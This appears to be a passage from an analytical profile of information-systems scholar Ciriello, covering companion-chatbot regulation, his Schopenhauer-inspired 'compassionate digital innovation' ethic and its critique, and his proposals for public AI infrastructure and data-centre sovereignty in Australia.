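Australia, New York and California introduced enforceable rules for companion chatbots between August and November 2025. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026), legal scholar Henry Fraser, psychologist Jessica Szczuka and Ciriello compared these rules with the voluntary measures of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

They divide the rules into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" keep children out and stop harmful output. Relational measures deal with unhealthy attachment, and accountability measures make companies assess risks and answer for them. Australia's code is strong on locks, blocks and accountability, with fines of up to A$49.9 million, but it does less about attachment. OpenAI's measures cover emotional reliance on the chatbot, but no regulator can enforce them.

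New York requires providers to remind users that they are talking to a machine, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Fraser and colleagues consider the reminders cheap and worthwhile but insufficient, because people can know what a chatbot is and still become attached to it. They also want the rules to cover general-purpose chatbots, which were involved in several of the most serious cases. They treat the reported deaths as warnings of how harm might happen, not as proof that chatbots caused the deaths.

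They mainly propose a general duty of care, which would oblige providers to look after users' interests without listing every danger in advance. This duty could cover harms that develop slowly, such as dependence, which no filter for forbidden content would catch. But companies would be less certain of what the law requires until regulators or courts had interpreted the duty. In the meantime, the authors want providers to introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, which Replika's users did not get in 2023.

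## Compassion as an ethic for technology, and his policy work

At the January 2024 conference where he presented the Replika study, Ciriello also argued for compassion as a moral standard for digital technology. He took the idea from Arthur Schopenhauer, a nineteenth-century German philosopher who believed that a blind, insatiable will drives all living things and makes suffering a normal part of life. Schopenhauer thought that art relieves suffering temporarily, and that morality begins when one person shares another's suffering and tries to end it.

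### Schopenhauer and principled resistance

In *Embracing Schopenhauer in the Information Systems Discipline* (2024), Ciriello recommends Schopenhauer's whole philosophy to his field and uses it to reinterpret some of the field's concepts. For example, he treats affordances (the actions a technology makes possible for a person) as representations, Schopenhauer's term for the world as someone perceives it. He also treats design as compassion and usefulness as a matter of aesthetics.

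He applied the same ideas to social media in a journal article, *Dear Schopenhauer* (2025). It argues that research on human flourishing, which traditionally follows Aristotle, often overlooks individual desires and cultural contexts. A designer can use Schopenhauer's ethics without accepting his metaphysics, since relieving suffering doesn't require belief in a universal will.

Ciriello also came to compassion by considering people who refuse to use algorithms. Researchers call this algorithm aversion and mostly attribute it to bias or irrationality, because they assume people judge a system by its usefulness. In *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should* (2024), Ciriello, Hannon and Gal argue that some people refuse on principle. A job applicant might accept that a screening program is accurate and still think a person should make the decision. Such resistance can be constructive, they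 argue, because it may bring these systems closer to what society needs and values.

They based this on an ethical analysis of earlier research, not on new data. Experiments by Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) give it some support. Consumers disapproved of algorithms making morally relevant trade-offs because they objected to decisions that simply maximise outcomes. They also objected to human employees trained to decide that way, so the use of an algorithm bothered them less than how the decision was made. But the HBS AI Institute, summarising research by Simon Friis and James Riley, says that much public hesitation is about performance rather than principle and should fade as AI improves, although people consider some uses wrong however well the AI performs.

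### Three assumptions about digital innovation

Ciriello developed the ethic most fully in *Compassionate Digital Innovation*, an opinion article for the *Information Systems Journal* that appeared online in August 2025. He wrote it with Mathiassen, with Emmanuelle Vaast, who had worked on the Replika study, and with Marten Risius, Marc Cheong and Helana Scheepers, all at Australian universities.

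The authors searched 244 highly rated journals and selected 116 relevant papers for a problematisation review. In this kind of review, researchers identify and question beliefs that a field takes for granted, without trying to cover everything published, so the 116 papers can't show how many scholars hold those beliefs. The authors cite better evidence of the field's priorities from Clarke and Davison, who analysed 659 articles in top journals and found that 90 per cent focused narrowly on economic benefits to a system's sponsor. Even so, a scholar can study a company's profits without believing that its technology does more good than harm.

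The first assumption they reject is that the benefits of digital innovation outweigh its harms. They object that the benefits go mostly to privileged people while the harms fall on others, such as the informal recyclers in poor countries who handle toxic electronic waste. This shows that the distribution may be unjust, but it doesn't show that the harms outweigh the benefits. Their revised version leaves out that comparison and is about whether vulnerable people benefit most. They admit that nobody yet knows how far this is true, though "the opposite seems to be the case".

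They also reject the assumption that calculating utility can settle whether an innovation is ethical. A cost-benefit total can hide harm to a minority, and companies can dismiss that harm as an unintended consequence. The authors ask why anyone should presume that foreseeable, recurring harms are unintended, when negligence, recklessness or malice could also explain them. This is their most useful point, because it makes companies answerable for harms they could have foreseen.

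Finally, they doubt that technology, corporate policy or regulation can adequately fix the harms, arguing that each treats symptoms and leaves the causes in place. More efficient computers can lead people to use more computing, which cancels the energy savings. Corporate responsibility programmes can become publicity, and lobbying can delay or weaken laws.

### Compassion and the three ethical theories

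The authors want scholars to judge technology by ethical pluralism, which combines three theories. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, deontologists by whether it respects moral duties, and virtue ethicists by the character of the person acting. They propose compassion as the link between the three theories because it aims to reduce suffering, can be a duty and is a virtue.

The duty comes from Schopenhauer's rule to hurt nobody and help everybody as much as you can. Applied to digital innovation, the authors say, it has three implications:

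- Innovation must serve the needs of all stakeholders.
- Vulnerable stakeholders take priority in proportion to their vulnerability.
- No expected benefit can justify harming a stakeholder.

They also distinguish emotional compassion, which responds to a particular person's suffering, from rational compassion, which uses evidence to help people who may be far away. They think technology needs both, because emotional compassion on its own can favour familiar people.

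The compassion ethic proposed by Ciriello and his co-authors demands more of business than an earlier proposal, because under their rule profit could never excuse harm. *Bringing compassion into information systems research* (2019) had asked researchers to pursue compassion and financial gain "with equal vigor".

It is harder to see how a pluralist ethic can rest on one value. Suppose a companion app's staff secretly read users' intimate messages, and no user ever finds out or suffers for it. Most people would still call this wrong. The authors can too, because they interpret "hurt nobody" as protecting dignity and autonomy. But then the act is wrong because it fails to respect people, which has little to do with relieving suffering.

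### Consequences and the ban on harm

A utilitarian could reply that less suffering is a consequence, so compassion is a version of the theory the authors criticise. The authors partly agree, since they accept that outcomes are one way to judge compassion. Their priority for the vulnerable is also compatible with consequentialism. Prioritarianism, a theory that is usually consequentialist, gives a benefit more weight if the person receiving it is worse off.

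The ban on harm is the main difference between this ethic and utilitarianism or prioritarianism. Suppose an automated welfare system would pay 10,000 people one week earlier but wrongly cut off 50. A utilitarian would compare the total benefit with the total harm, and a prioritarian would give extra weight to the 50. Under the ban, the agency could not launch the system until it had fixed the errors.

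Few innovations would pass such a strict test. The authors write that all innovations create winners and losers, and they want privileged people to bear more of the burdens. The ban would forbid this if a burden counts as a harm, but the authors don't define the difference between the two. In their guidance for researchers, they ask only whether a study avoids "foreseeable harm". That is easier to follow, but it requires people to predict consequences.

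### When vulnerable groups conflict

Priority by vulnerability works well when one side is clearly weaker, as with a phone manufacturer and the people who take apart its discarded phones. It gives less guidance when both sides are vulnerable. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, for example, protecting children conflicted with sparing lonely adults distress. The rule probably favours the children. The ban on harm, taken literally, would forbid both keeping the feature and removing it.

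The authors acknowledge that such dilemmas exist, and mention content moderators, who look at distressing material so that others don't have to. They rely on good judgement in each situation, on involving the people affected, and on revising a design as its effects become known. They offer no method for ranking vulnerable groups. With Replika, this approach might have led to better age checks or a warning before the change, which would have hurt fewer people. But some conflicts would remain, and compassionate people could disagree about them.

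The same problem can arise with a single user. The authors interpret Schopenhauer as telling us to treat people as they want to be treated, which guards against paternalism. But a user may want a companion that is gradually replacing their friends. Respecting that wish and preventing later suffering then require different things from the provider.

### Doubts about regulation

Ciriello has called for bans, fines and shutdowns for providers of companion apps, but he also has doubts about regulation. These positions are compatible, since the compassion article describes appropriate regulation as "necessary, but not sufficient" and says that badly designed rules can make harms worse.

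The objection about symptoms does apply to some of his own proposals. If governments outlawed claims of "genuine empathy", as Ciriello and Chen want, a company could change its advertising without changing its chatbot. The duty of care that Fraser and colleagues propose would go further, since it could cover the chatbot's design.

The authors propose "systemic transformations" instead, but the lobbying and political deadlock they blame for weak regulation would probably obstruct larger reforms even more. They also say that everyone involved in digital innovation shares responsibility for its harms. Without a clearer division of tasks, a company could use that statement to shift blame onto its users.

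### The Routledge book

Ciriello's book *Compassionate Digital Innovation* shares its main title with the article. The publisher's page lists it at 156 pages with a 2027 copyright date, although his own profile dates it to 2026. According to the publisher's description, five features of digital systems produce predictable tensions at scale: amplification, personalisation, persistence, automation and simulation.

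A companion app has most of the five features: it adapts to its user, keeps what the user has told it, replies without human staff and imitates affection. Amplification is easier to see on social media, where a feed can spread one angry post to millions of people. If such features make harm predictable, companies have less excuse for calling it accidental, so the list strengthens the article's argument about unintended consequences. A stricter test would be to use the five features to predict which harms a new product will cause, and then check whether those harms occur.

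*Compassionate Digital Innovation* has separate chapters applying compassion to the use of social media, the governance of Web3 and the design of AI. Web3 is a loose term for online services that run on blockchains and are supposed to give users more control. Later chapters move from cultivating compassion in oneself to organising for it, and the last is about what public digital infrastructure could look like. According to its description, the book goes beyond "personal responsibility" to include regulatory reform, public-interest alternatives and resistance to extractive business models. Those proposals would begin to answer who should do what.

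The publisher's page has four endorsements but no independent reviews. The endorsers are two founders of AI organisations, a poet and a minister who founded a think tank, so their praise is little guide to how scholars will receive the argument. One of them, the chief executive of Jaimee AI, links the book to the company's commitment to women's well-being. The article had warned of "compassion-washing", in which companies use the language of compassion to justify harmful or empty practices. Nothing suggests that Jaimee AI is doing this, but the endorsement shows how easily a company can adopt that language.

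### Public digital infrastructure

Ciriello had proposed public alternatives before the article or the book came out. In April 2025, he published *Safeguarding Australia's sovereignty with public digital infrastructure* in The Policymaker, a publication of the Australian Public Policy Institute. He argued that Australia should treat digital platforms for young people as essential services, like water or electricity, because foreign companies now decide what the platforms promote and how they use children's data.

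His plan has five parts. Platforms for young people would need safeguards and independent audits, much as toys need safety certificates. Australia would build its own data centres, AI laboratories and educational services. A digital youth ombudsman would investigate complaints and intervene when platforms cause harm. First Nations people would share in governance, partly through an Indigenous AI advisory council. Australia would also work on common rules with partners such as the European Union, New Zealand and Canada.

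The article opens with Ella, an imagined 13-year-old in 2035 whose AI tutor is a more constant companion than her friends, teachers or parents. Public ownership would remove the profit motive, but Ella could become just as attached to a government tutor. The audits for emotional dependency would therefore matter more for Ella than who owns the software.

A government can also misuse data. The compassion article criticises the US tax authority's agreement to share confidential taxpayer records with immigration officials for deportations. Public infrastructure would need independent checks on the government as well as on companies.

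### An AI system for trade and nutrition policy

Ciriello has also helped build a small public-interest system. *Policymakers need sovereign AI, not commercial gadgets* (Ciriello, Thow and Chen, 2026) describes the prototype, which helps officials find evidence on trade and nutrition. Anne-Marie Thow, a professor at Ciriello's university, studies how economic policy affects food and public health. GIZ, the German development agency, supported the project, and people from national governments, the United Nations and non-governmental organisations helped design it.

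The team chose the subject because a trade agreement can limit what a government may do about public health. An official drafting a food policy may need to know the health evidence and the trade obligations, and a chatbot that gets an obligation wrong could undermine the policy. Officials also can't safely enter confidential material into commercial tools. In New South Wales, a contractor had uploaded sensitive information on more than 2,000 residents to ChatGPT.

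The researchers first collected open-access, peer-reviewed studies, chosen partly for geographic diversity and usefulness to poorer countries, and indexed them by hand. They then used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds passages in the collection relevant to an official's question, and a language model uses them to write an answer with links to the sources. They aimed to give officials several perspectives they could check, rather than tell them what to do. This method makes errors easier to spot but doesn't rule them out, because an answer can misstate a source that it cites correctly.

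In workshops, policy specialists asked the tool realistic questions and criticised the results. The team concluded that the main difficulty was institutional, because someone has to keep updating and re-indexing the evidence and watching for bias. Of the two platforms the researchers tested, the web-based one was cheaper and easier to access, while the locally run one protected data better and was easier to adapt. English-language research still dominated the answers.

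Drawing on this experience, they recommend that governments treat AI in core policy areas as public infrastructure, pay for teams to maintain it and give citizens a say in its development. These are plausible lessons from a pilot, but the article reports neither accuracy figures nor whether any government used the tool for a real decision. It also doesn't name the language model or the two platforms, so readers can't judge how much the prototype depended on commercial suppliers.

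### Data centres and the limits of sovereignty

In 2026, Ciriello extended the argument to data centres in *To Avoid US-Style AI Backlash, Australian Data Centres Need Collective Sovereignty*, written for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He proposes public stakes in critical data centres, reserved computing capacity for users such as schools and hospitals, and an enforceable say for local communities. He compares opponents of data centres to the Luddites, who in his account resisted machines that lowered wages and concentrated power. This applies the algorithm-aversion paper's argument about refusal on principle to whole towns.

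He would let communities veto projects "where harms outweigh benefits". This means weighing total harms against total benefits, which the compassion article had rejected as a way to justify harm. The new standard is looser than the article's but more practical, since every data centre uses land and power that somebody else might want.

Other policy researchers doubt that full independence is possible. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can fully separate itself from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on. The Georgetown research centre CSET recommends thinking in terms of partial sovereignty, because real AI systems mix domestic and foreign parts. Ciriello's position is closer to theirs than the titles of his work suggest. He writes that Australia "cannot and should not build everything alone", and he wants it to join other countries in bargaining for better terms.

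Ciriello has also written about policy outside technology. In an August 2025 article listed on his author page at The Policymaker, he proposed incentives to invest in index funds instead of homes, along with stronger protection for renters.

### Advice to government and media work

According to his profile at the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Ciriello has advised the New South Wales Department of Education and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The profile doesn't give dates, topics or his role. Neither body appears to have confirmed this publicly, so the claim rests on his own biography.

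In September 2025, the regulator acted on an issue Ciriello had campaigned about. It registered six enforceable codes to protect children from harmful content, including content from companion chatbots, as AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025) reported. Industry drafted the codes, which makes it hard to trace any outside adviser's influence. TechRadar has reported that the Australian government wants to ban chatbots that create "emotional intimacy", a plan that critics call "Orwellian". After testing Nomi, Ciriello had suggested a narrower ban that would spare companions with essential safeguards.

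In *AI chatbots exploiting 10-year-old children*, a report by the Sydney radio station 2ser, Ciriello called for better regulation as more adolescents turn to chatbots for therapy, companionship and advice. The station introduced him as an AI expert who warned that companies were using chatbots to collect children's private data. The report also cites the eSafety Commissioner's warning that children as young as 10 were using such chatbots.
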